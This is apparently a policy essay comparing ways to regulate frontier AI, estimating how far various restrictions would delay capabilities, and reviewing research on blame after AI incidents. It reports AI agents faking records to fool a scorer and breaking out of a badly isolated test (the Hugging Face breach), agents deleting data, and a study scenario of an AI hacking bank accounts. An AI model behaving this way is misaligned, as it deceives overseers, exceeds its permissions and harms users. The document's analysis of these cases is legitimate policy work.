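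Pretraining continued to produce gains, and in November 2026 METR calculated from OpenAI's data that these had become about seven times faster since early that year. That is faster than scaling laws would predict, so better methods probably account for much of it. If so, the same number of training operations would produce more capability each year, which is another reason a compute threshold set in 2024 can miss dangerous models.

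Legislators could instead regulate any model that shows dangerous behaviour. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for such behaviour.

### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, who went on to work on AI policy in the Trump White House, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI companies as a whole. For example, the law could cover companies that spend more than $1 billion in a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. They compare this to bank regulation. Regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They can approve drugs one at a time because nothing a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory makes that drug riskier.

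The approach covers risks that don't come from any one model. A rival government might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or a capable agent might work with a weaker model that knows about dangerous viruses. It also avoids the question of when an updated model counts as a new one. The company would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and would report major decisions between those reports.

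Regulating the company suits the Hugging Face breach better than regulating models or their uses, because most of the failures were in how OpenAI ran its tests. A regulator with authority over the company could have examined those tests regardless of the models' size or whether OpenAI planned to sell them.

A company might try to stay below the spending line by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already handles this by counting companies under common control together, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit they have no good answer to the risk that dangerous capabilities will spread to companies below the line. Progress in open-weight models since they wrote has made that objection more serious.

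Ball and Ramakrishnan say that rules targeting the company could range from requirements to publish information to constant inspections and operating licences like those for nuclear power plants. Rules at the strict end would restrict training far more than SB 1047. Ball's own draft bill is near the mild end. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require companies that had spent $1 billion over three years to publish safety frameworks, including their criteria for stopping training. Under the bill, courts hearing lawsuits should consider who had "material control", the ability and legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm, which would often be the deployer. For three years, states could not impose new duties in four areas, including discrimination and mental health, on how developers train, test or release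 models, but they could still regulate uses.

### The laws that followed

California, New York and the European Union have each combined these targets.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 1, 2026 |
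| New York's RAISE Act | The same companies as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, but with 72 hours to report incidents and a disclosure statement to file | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model; for the largest, also test it, reduce serious risks and secure it | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
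| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Makers and deployers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit | Control risks before sale and supervise the system in use | Most duties start in December 2027 |

SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, uses a model threshold to identify developers and a revenue threshold to identify the large ones. The model threshold counts computing power used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, fixing a problem with older thresholds. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the same law. The difference is large, because SB 53 does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk and has no clause on damages. Legislators had also dropped a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold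 from $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The law does, however, require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, by default every three months, and can be penalized for breaking their own published framework.

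Its definition of a critical incident is narrower. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach caused neither. A model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents faked records, apparently to fool an automated scorer, so lawyers could disagree about whether this qualifies.

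New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the changes cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is less like a licence to train than it sounds, because the statement mostly lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

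The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* provides that nothing in the act stops a developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a catastrophe. Developers can therefore blame the deployer or the user in court, whereas California's SB 1047 would have barred them from shifting liability by contract.

With Illinois's audit law, three states now regulate frontier developers, and all three laws are exposed to the federal challenges that Trump ordered in December 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. This is largely true of the state laws, which let companies write their own frameworks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes federal minimum standards and would let senior officials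 halt dangerous development for 72 hours before they had to ask a court for more time. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047, published its own plan for federal rules on June 2, 2026, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring adequate safety, and gives separate duties to each company in the chain. If hiring software like Workday's is built on another company's general-purpose model, the model's developer must document the model for the companies that build on it. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test it and reduce that risk. The software's maker will have to control the risks of using it to choose employees and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer, as deployer, will have to follow the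 instructions, assign trained staff to supervise the software and keep its logs. Each company remains responsible for its own duties even if another fails to meet theirs.

The EU has been able to enforce its duties on general-purpose models since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its rules on high-risk uses were due to start that month too, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. The EU's law began as a way to regulate uses, but for now it is stricter on the companies that train models.

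American states regulate the internal use of models more broadly than Europe does. California's law can cover a model from the start of training, while the European duties may not apply to a research model that its developer never sells.

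## How far each kind of crackdown would delay more capable AI

None of the laws in California, New York or Europe limits how fast a company may improve its models, but on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. After training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable.

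The release pause resembles a deployment rule, while the delay and the 14-day wait resemble training rules. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work, and had limited its own use of one frontier model pending further testing.

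Amodei called a six-week delay to a training run "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In a reply the next day from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated that postponing the run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

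### A formula for the delay

A restriction rarely stops all progress. If progress continues at a fraction *f* of its normal speed during a restriction of length *L*, then:

delay = (1 − *f*) × *L*

A complete stop (*f* = 0) for 42 days causes a delay of 42 days, and half speed for 42 days causes a delay of 21. A two-day delay implies that *f* is 1 − 2/42, or about 0.95, and a three-day delay implies about 0.93. So the AI Futures estimate implies that progress continues at 93 to 95% of its usual speed while the pretraining run waits.

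Postponing a pretraining run should delay more capable AI by less than the length of the postponement, because pretraining is only one stage of the work. Researchers can keep testing methods on small models, preparing data and improving existing models with reinforcement learning. If Anthropic starts a run in January instead of November, it can use what its researchers learned in between, so the finished model should be better than the one the earlier run would have produced. Rival companies also keep working, so the best model from any company would be delayed even less.

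Amodei expects a larger effect. He wrote that smaller-scale research would make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If that means no more than half, *f* is at most 0.5 and the delay is at least three weeks. The two estimates may measure different things, since a model can arrive five weeks late and still be nearly as good as the one the company would otherwise have had by then. Lifland also thinks the AI Futures figure is slightly too low.

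*L* is uncertain too. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have turned to the later stages anyway. If ordinary scheduling would have delayed the run by two weeks anyway, the restriction effectively lasts only four of the six weeks. *L* could also be longer than six weeks, because Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

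### What the forecast assumes

The AI Futures model measures progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. In the model, a capability arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level. The first major milestone is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To set the level for that milestone, the forecasters first extrapolated from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. In August they added two alternative trends, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

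As AI does more of the research, it improves training methods faster, which produces AI that is better at research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect this loop to become the main driver of progress very soon. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

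The delay estimates depend on that forecast. If AI-run research runs into obstacles, such as experiments that take months however clever the researcher is, a rule restricting it will cause less delay than the model predicts. Postponing a pretraining run might then cause more delay, because companies would depend more on large runs for progress.

### Keeping new models out of research

Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would cause a longer delay than the postponed run if the company keeps the wait in place throughout the period when AI is taking over research. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months, but calls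 the assumptions generous because they apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027. These delay estimates are all medians of wide ranges.

The delay can exceed the wait because delays accumulate. A model that joins the research late contributes less to its successor, which then arrives late too. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures model, so their figures don't independently support Lifland's. They say the delays aren't longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

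Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for slowing capability improvements and suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would cause a shorter delay than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is now offering to slow to about 85. The ratio of those speeds corresponds to an *f* of 0.94.

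A stricter rule could ban the use of AI in capabilities research altogether. If AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, removing it would reduce *f* to 1/1.7, or 0.59, and a year under the rule would delay progress by about five months. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share stayed the same across that range, the delay would be between about two and seven months. The delay from such a rule would also grow over time as AI does more of the research.

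One of the four proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) falls between these options. It would let companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Today a nine-month-old model would still be of some use in research, but it would be far out of date if models were improving several times faster.

### Compute caps and licences

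*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the explosion of AI-run research by a year. In its illustrative example, capabilities research takes 64% of an uncapped company's computing power, so the cap would cut that research's computing power by more than three-quarters. If the explosion would otherwise have come a year after the cap began, a one-year delay would mean two years of progress at half speed. Progress slows by less than the cut in computing power because researchers can drop their least promising experiments first.

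One stricter version in the August proposals would require companies to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Requiring 100% for customers would halt capability research, and Lifland and colleagues see that rule as a temporary measure until better ones are ready.

A cap on AI R&D compute takes effect at once, whereas a limit on which models may do research matters more later. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore favours combining the two, if politics allows.

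A licence requirement would delay AI mostly by making companies wait for officials to decide. If a regulator took 90 days to approve each large training run, and the company's research continued at 90% of normal speed in the meantime, each application would delay the company by nine days, or less if it applied early. The duties in California's vetoed SB 1047 would probably have caused a shorter delay, because a developer could have written its safety protocol while preparing the run.

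Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. A block would last until the company made the model safe enough or reached the same capability through runs that did not need approval. Nobody can estimate that delay without knowing how often officials would block models, and Lifland expects such decisions to involve contested judgments because nobody can currently assess the risks well.

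### Restricting sales

A deployment crackdown may not slow research at first, and could even speed it up, because a developer barred from serving customers can use that computing power for something else. In Larsen and Dean's example, customers take 19% of the company's computing power and capabilities research takes 64%. If a ban ended all sales and the company gave the whole 19% to research, research computing would rise by about 30%.

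Gan (2026) reaches a related result in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models a developer dividing its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but moving it from capabilities research delays them. The model starts with computing power the developer has already committed to, so it describes the early part of a crackdown better than later years, when lost sales reduce how much the developer can buy.

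A deployment rule could eventually delay stronger models through that loss of revenue. Suppose a company with 100 units of computing power would normally triple it to 300 in a year, but lower sales and nervous investors mean it only reaches 200, which is short by a factor of 1.5. At the old growth rate, catching up would take log 1.5 / log 3 of a year, which is 0.37 years or about 4.4 months. The delay formula gives the same answer, with *f* equal to log 2 / log 3, or 0.63, for 12 months.

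This takes a severe crackdown. The company bought 100 new units that year instead of 200. Age checks for chatbots or approval steps for agents would hardly halve a company's purchases, though a ban on agents in most businesses might. Companies also order chips and data centres well in advance, so the effect would come late, and they can spend money they have already raised. Anthropic's stock market debut in November brought in $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the slowdown, which suggests that investors did not panic, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

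The 4.4-month estimate is also based on the assumption that progress depends on computing power alone. If better methods also triple efficiency every year, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year but only sixfold in the crackdown year, and catching up takes only about 2.2 months. But researchers need computing power to test new methods, so the crackdown could slow efficiency gains too. If efficiency only doubled that year, the delay would again be 4.4 months.

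Developers would also lose feedback, since they train on some of their customers' conversations. In Larsen and Dean's example, the conversations used for training take up 2% of the company's computing power, about a tenth of what it uses to serve customers. Losing them would probably matter most for tasks that only a person can judge, such as giving advice. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is correct without customer feedback.

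Access rules would delay more capable AI even less, judging by how Anthropic kept training new models during its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. The bills in Congress on liability for agents would cause delay partly through their financial effects, as a deployment rule would.

### What Moonshot expects to lose

Chinese developers had been using Nvidia's chips through overseas data centres. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely lost access to chips overseas.

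If each release still improves on the last by about as much as before, a doubled gap means an *f* of 0.5, and a year without the chips would set Moonshot back six months. The delay would be shorter if the company held a model back until it was a bigger improvement. The sources may also have had reasons to exaggerate, such as persuading Washington that its rule works or Beijing that Moonshot needs help. Still, losing chips for a year would plausibly hurt Moonshot more than losing customers for a year would hurt an American developer, because a company that loses its chips has none to move from sales to research.

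### Delays measured in doublings

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026), METR reported that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. The table shows how far behind each delay would leave models on the day an unrestricted model would have reached 27 hours.

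| Restriction | Delay | Doublings lost | Time horizon instead of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed six weeks, by Lifland's estimate | 2–3 days | 0.02–0.03 | About 26.6 hours |
| 14-day wait throughout, by Lifland's estimate for white-collar automation | About 4 weeks | 0.3 | 23 hours |
| No progress at all for six weeks | 42 days | 0.4 | 21 hours |
| Compute doubles instead of tripling for a year | 2.2–4.4 months | 0.6–1.2 | 12–18 hours |
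| 60-day wait throughout, by Gould and Bostock's estimate | 126 days | 1.2 | 12 hours |
| Half speed for a year, based on Moonshot's expectation | 6 months | 1.7 | 9 hours |
| 15% cap on research compute, by Larsen and Dean's estimate | About a year | 3.3 | 3 hours |

The conversion assumes a steady doubling time. If AI-run research speeds up progress as the forecasters expect, each month of delay will equal more doublings than the table shows.

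### Rivals, enforcement and time

A restriction on one developer delays the most capable AI in the world by no more than that developer's lead. If a company is two months ahead and stops for six, an unrestricted rival reaches the same point two months after the company would have. This limit applies to Anthropic's measures, which bind no other company, and to any American law. Amodei estimated that American companies' models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies kept up their speed, an American law could therefore delay the first arrival of a capability by at most about 6 to 12 months.

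Chinese developers might not keep up their pace if they rely on copying American models, and Lifland and colleagues point out that they would also have fewer new methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, a larger advantage than a few months' lead in research. Chip controls are meant to preserve that advantage, and Amodei supports three bills to tighten them, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. A slowdown that long would require an agreement with China.

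A rule that only stopped releases would hardly slow research, because the developer could still use the model internally. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a rule that would also restrict internal use. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model, and could use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. The rule would allow training to continue during the wait, partly because a halt would let better methods accumulate and cause a sudden jump afterwards.

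To enforce a limit on research, an inspector would have to know what a company's chips are doing. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade almost any such limit by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. This applies to a waiting period as much as to a compute cap. The proposed remedy is for companies to log every job and outside auditors to check the totals. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in the fuller version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, which is 40% more than the rule allows.

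Developers can also game limits on a model's test results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that somebody could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly and so comply with the limit. They would still welcome a perplexity limit alongside other rules.

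The length of a rule can matter more than its severity. A 10% slowdown that lasted three years would delay progress by 3.6 months, more than twice the delay from a complete six-week stop. But companies may make up some of the delay when a rule ends, if they have saved up money, chips and ideas and can use them all at once.

### Changing the assumptions

Postponing the pretraining run has a small effect whether Lifland or Amodei is right about *f*. Even if all of Anthropic's research had stopped, the delay would have been six weeks, or less than half a doubling. The effect would be larger only if the postponement were longer or other companies joined it.

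The estimates for waiting periods are much less certain, because they depend on how much of the research AI does. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution and progress soon returns to its older, slower rate, keeping new models out of research for 60 days would delay progress very little. If AI-run research takes off in 2027, the same rule could set progress back by more than one doubling.

A cap on research computing should substantially delay more capable AI whether people or AI agents do the research, since both need computing power to run experiments. The exception would be a period when good ideas mattered far more than experiments. Limiting the use of AI to produce those ideas would then work better than a cap.

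Sales restrictions could either speed up or slow down AI research in the first year. Research would speed up if the developer moved its spare computing power there, and slow down if investors left quickly. A delay becomes more likely over several years, but only a very large loss of business would cause as much delay in that time as a modest cap on research could cause in one year.

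## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Caps on the computing power used for AI research would delay more capable AI much longer than rules about products or users would, but no government has yet imposed such a cap in response to an AI incident.

| Incident | Leading explanation | Whom people blamed, first and later | What followed | Did it limit training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
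| Uber crash, 2018 | A distracted safety driver in a badly supervised test | The driver, then also Uber; only the driver faced charges | Arizona's governor barred Uber from testing on public roads | Indirectly, by stopping road tests |
| Tesla crash, 2019 | A distracted driver who relied on Autopilot | The driver, then also Tesla | A jury awarded damages | No |
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | A wrong answer on the airline's website | The customer, for not checking, then the airline | A tribunal awarded damages | No |
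| Cruise crash, 2023 | Software that misread a collision | The human driver who hit the woman, then Cruise | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Indirectly, by stopping driverless tests |
| Deaths of Setzer and Raine, 2024–25 | Dangerous product design, which OpenAI disputes | The companies, then (in OpenAI's defence) Raine's own misuse | Age limits, parental controls, bills in Congress | No |
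| Agents that deleted data, 2025–26 | Excessive permissions | Mostly the companies around the agent, though Amazon blamed its engineer | Companies added reviews, delays and separate test data | No |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Misuse by state-backed hackers | The hackers throughout | Anthropic banned accounts and improved detection | No |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Weak safeguards on a public feature | Users, then X and xAI | X restricted the feature, and the EU banned nudification tools | No |
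| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 2026 | A killer whom OpenAI had banned but not reported | The killer, then OpenAI | Lawsuits over damages and the handling of threats | No |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | A badly isolated test of models that looked for ways to cheat | An unknown attacker, then OpenAI | Lawsuits, and bills on liability, audits and shutdown powers | No law did, but OpenAI paused some training |

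The suspensions of Uber's and Cruise's road tests came closest to a government limit on training, because both companies developed their software on public streets. For frontier models, the developers set the strictest limits themselves. OpenAI paused some training after the breach, and Anthropic delayed a training run although no incident had prompted it.

In most of these cases, people first blamed an individual close to the harm, such as a driver, a customer or a user. The company came under scrutiny later, often after investigators or plaintiffs obtained its records.

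### What experiments and polls found

Awad and Levine (2020) tested whether people blame a human or a machine more when both contribute to a death. In their five studies, participants read about a car with two drivers, one steering and the other watching, ready to take over. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In some versions, only the watching driver made a mistake, by taking over and swerving into a pedestrian. In others, both made mistakes. The steering driver kept the car on course to hit a pedestrian, and the watching driver failed to intervene. In the main studies, participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on a scale from 0 to 100.

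When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver heavily, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives average blame ratings for a car that steers itself while a person watches, as with Tesla's Autopilot. The person averaged 73 and the machine 57. The machine averaged 68 for the same mistake when a second machine was watching it.

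The gap between human and machine was 17 points in the first study, which had 786 participants, and 11 points when 375 people read realistic newspaper articles. In a nationally representative American sample of 2,000 people, it shrank to 2.6 points, a difference that is statistically reliable but unlikely to change a verdict. Awad and Levine feared that juries would be too lenient with carmakers and that federal rules might have to compensate. The Florida jury did assign the driver twice as much responsibility as Tesla, but its punitive damages left the company owing far more.

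Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no leniency towards machines. In three studies with 628 participants, covering driving, medicine and military decisions, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, human or machine. The humans and machines in these scenarios acted independently, whereas one of Awad and Levine's drivers was always watching the other. This difference cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because Awad and Levine's participants blamed the person more even when the machine was watching. Other research is divided too. According to *The Double Standard of Ownership*, people generally blame artificial agents less than humans, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

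*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story about a general-purpose AI system that hacks bank accounts, which is closer to the recent cases. When the user had ordered the hack, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI's blame at 74 and the user's at 50. The AI's rating did not rise when it also set its own goal of gaining power. People may therefore blame a model that takes a forbidden shortcut about as much as one that tries to seize control.

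A later experiment added a developer to the story. In one version, the developer released the system knowing that it could help attack banks, and participants gave the malicious user a blame score of 88 and the developer 78. In another, the user meant no harm and the developer had skipped proper security tests. Participants saw the developer and the AI as causing the losses about equally. They gave the user a blame score of 36, compared with 50 in the story without a developer, while their judgments of the AI hardly changed.

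These participants rated each party separately, so they could give everybody a high score. Jurors usually have to divide 100% among the parties. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault this way among a victim, a user, a deployer and an AI system. Each participant judged two of four accidents, one of which involved lost business data. Only 36% gave the AI any fault. The AI received much less blame than Carro and Lagnado found, perhaps because these mock jurors had first learned a legal definition of fault.

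The researchers then told the participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. If an AI system were like an employee, its whole share would pass to the deployer. But in 73% of the verdicts where participants had blamed the AI, they moved at least part of its share to the user or the victim.

Suppose a juror first assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the AI's share goes to the deployer, the deployer has 55%. If the juror instead scales up the other three shares to total 100%, the deployer gets 47%, the user 41% and the victim 12%. Only 27% of the verdicts moved more blame to the user or victim than this scaling would. Much of the shift may therefore come from rescaling rather than sympathy for the deployer, but the victim loses money whatever the cause.

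The way people write about AI seems to affect blame less than the facts of a case do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 Americans ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself by responsibility for various harms, before and after reading articles. Articles that described AI in human terms changed the rankings no more than articles that avoided such terms. This is some evidence that the "anthropomorphizing" the FTC's chairman objects to does not shift blame, at least after a single reading.

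After news that AI systems had broken out of internal tests, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible, and 56% chose the company that had built and deployed the system. Another 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, and 7% chose the company whose systems the AI had entered. When asked about prevention, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage and 61% wanted stricter government regulation of testing. At least a quarter must have wanted both, so many people did not see liability as a substitute for regulation.

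In the United States, Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) found that 59% of adults wanted people to be able to hold developers or deployers liable, while 20% wanted Congress to protect the companies. Demand Progress is an advocacy group, and its question gave an AI service that helps somebody build a biological or chemical weapon as an example of what the protection would cover. This probably reduced support for protecting the companies somewhat.

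Almost none of this research separates the developer from the deployer. Hou and colleagues, YouGov and Demand Progress combined the two in their questions. Nguyen and colleagues included only a deployer, reasoning that two companies would settle their shares of responsibility by contract. The studies therefore give little evidence on whether the public would blame Anthropic or Cursor for an incident like the PocketOS deletion.

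### The person nearest the failure

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, offers an explanation for why blame often falls on someone with little control. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, a moral crumple zone, such as the safety driver in Tempe, protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. In one of Elish's examples, the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps, but the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error.

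Some accidents produce no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had traced the fault. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after accidents that attract immediate publicity and in which an operator seems to have had a chance to intervene.

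Both conditions held in Tempe. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) also applies the idea to the Kiro outage, which Amazon attributed to "user error" although the engineer could not have interrupted the deletion. The paper adds that Amazon's rule requiring two people to approve changes had never covered AI agents. But the comparison with Tempe is loose, because Vasquez got a criminal record and the engineer did not. In the Hugging Face breach, nobody was supervising the agents the way Vasquez was supposed to supervise the car, so blame passed quickly to OpenAI.

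*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026), an opinion article in the journal PNAS, discusses the blame people direct at the AI itself. Scholars have often dismissed this blame as scapegoating that lets engineers and executives avoid responsibility. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but they propose using people's complaints as clues to what went wrong.

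Killoran and Park sort the complaints into ignorance, diminished control and condemnation. If people say they have no idea how a system reached its answer, its makers have probably explained too little. If people say the system overruled them, an institution has probably given it too much authority. If people say the system did something unacceptable, Killoran and Park would examine its design, training and deployment together.

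The article's main example is a 2023 lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over an algorithm that allegedly denied care doctors had approved. The plaintiffs allege that the insurer knew 90% of the algorithm's denials were wrong, while UnitedHealth says that people made every coverage decision. Under the article's scheme, an investigator would respond to complaints about being overruled by examining the insurer's procedures, which seems sensible. The scheme is less useful for the Hugging Face breach, because most reactions to the breach would count as condemnation, and that category doesn't help an investigator tell whether the cause was a badly run test or badly chosen rewards in training. The article also does not test whether any type of complaint predicts who turns out to be responsible.

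### Five factors

Five factors might determine who gets the blame and what rule follows: whether someone meant harm, whether a deployer could have prevented it, whether a rival product avoided failure, who controlled the records and the first public account, and whether somebody had already drafted a remedy. These factors come from the cases, so we should expect them to fit. The experiments provide independent evidence only on intent and prevention.

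Intent has a large effect on blame. The user in Carro and Lagnado's story was rated 87 for blame after ordering a hack and 50 after carelessly asking for money. But a developer who had known of the danger still received blame when the user was malicious, and the same pattern appears in the cases. Regulators pursued X although users had requested every picture, and British Columbia sued OpenAI although the Tumbler Ridge killer had acted deliberately. When the wrongdoer is dead, anonymous or abroad, victims and governments look for someone else they can hold responsible.

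Who could have prevented the harm is a better guide to the remedy. Replit, Railway and X each changed something they controlled within days or weeks. The party that could have prevented the harm is often the deployer, but Railway was a hosting company and OpenAI was testing its own models. If the easiest precaution is one a developer must take in its own lab, such as isolating test servers, people who want to prevent a repeat will ask for rules on testing.

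There is little evidence on how rival products affect blame, and none of the experiments varied this factor. A safer alternative can help prove a design claim, as GPT-5's better answers about suicide may help the Raines. Whether it affects who gets blamed in the first place is less obvious. Other companies' chatbots also made bikini pictures of real women, but this did not protect xAI from blame. California sued only OpenAI over agents that broke out of tests, although Anthropic had disclosed similar intrusions months earlier.

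Records and first accounts matter most in the early days. Elish describes how coverage of the Tempe crash turned to the safety driver soon after police released video of her looking down, and how the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators published their first findings about the software two months later. Hugging Face also gave the first account in its case, but it didn't have OpenAI's logs, and for five days its account pointed towards misuse.

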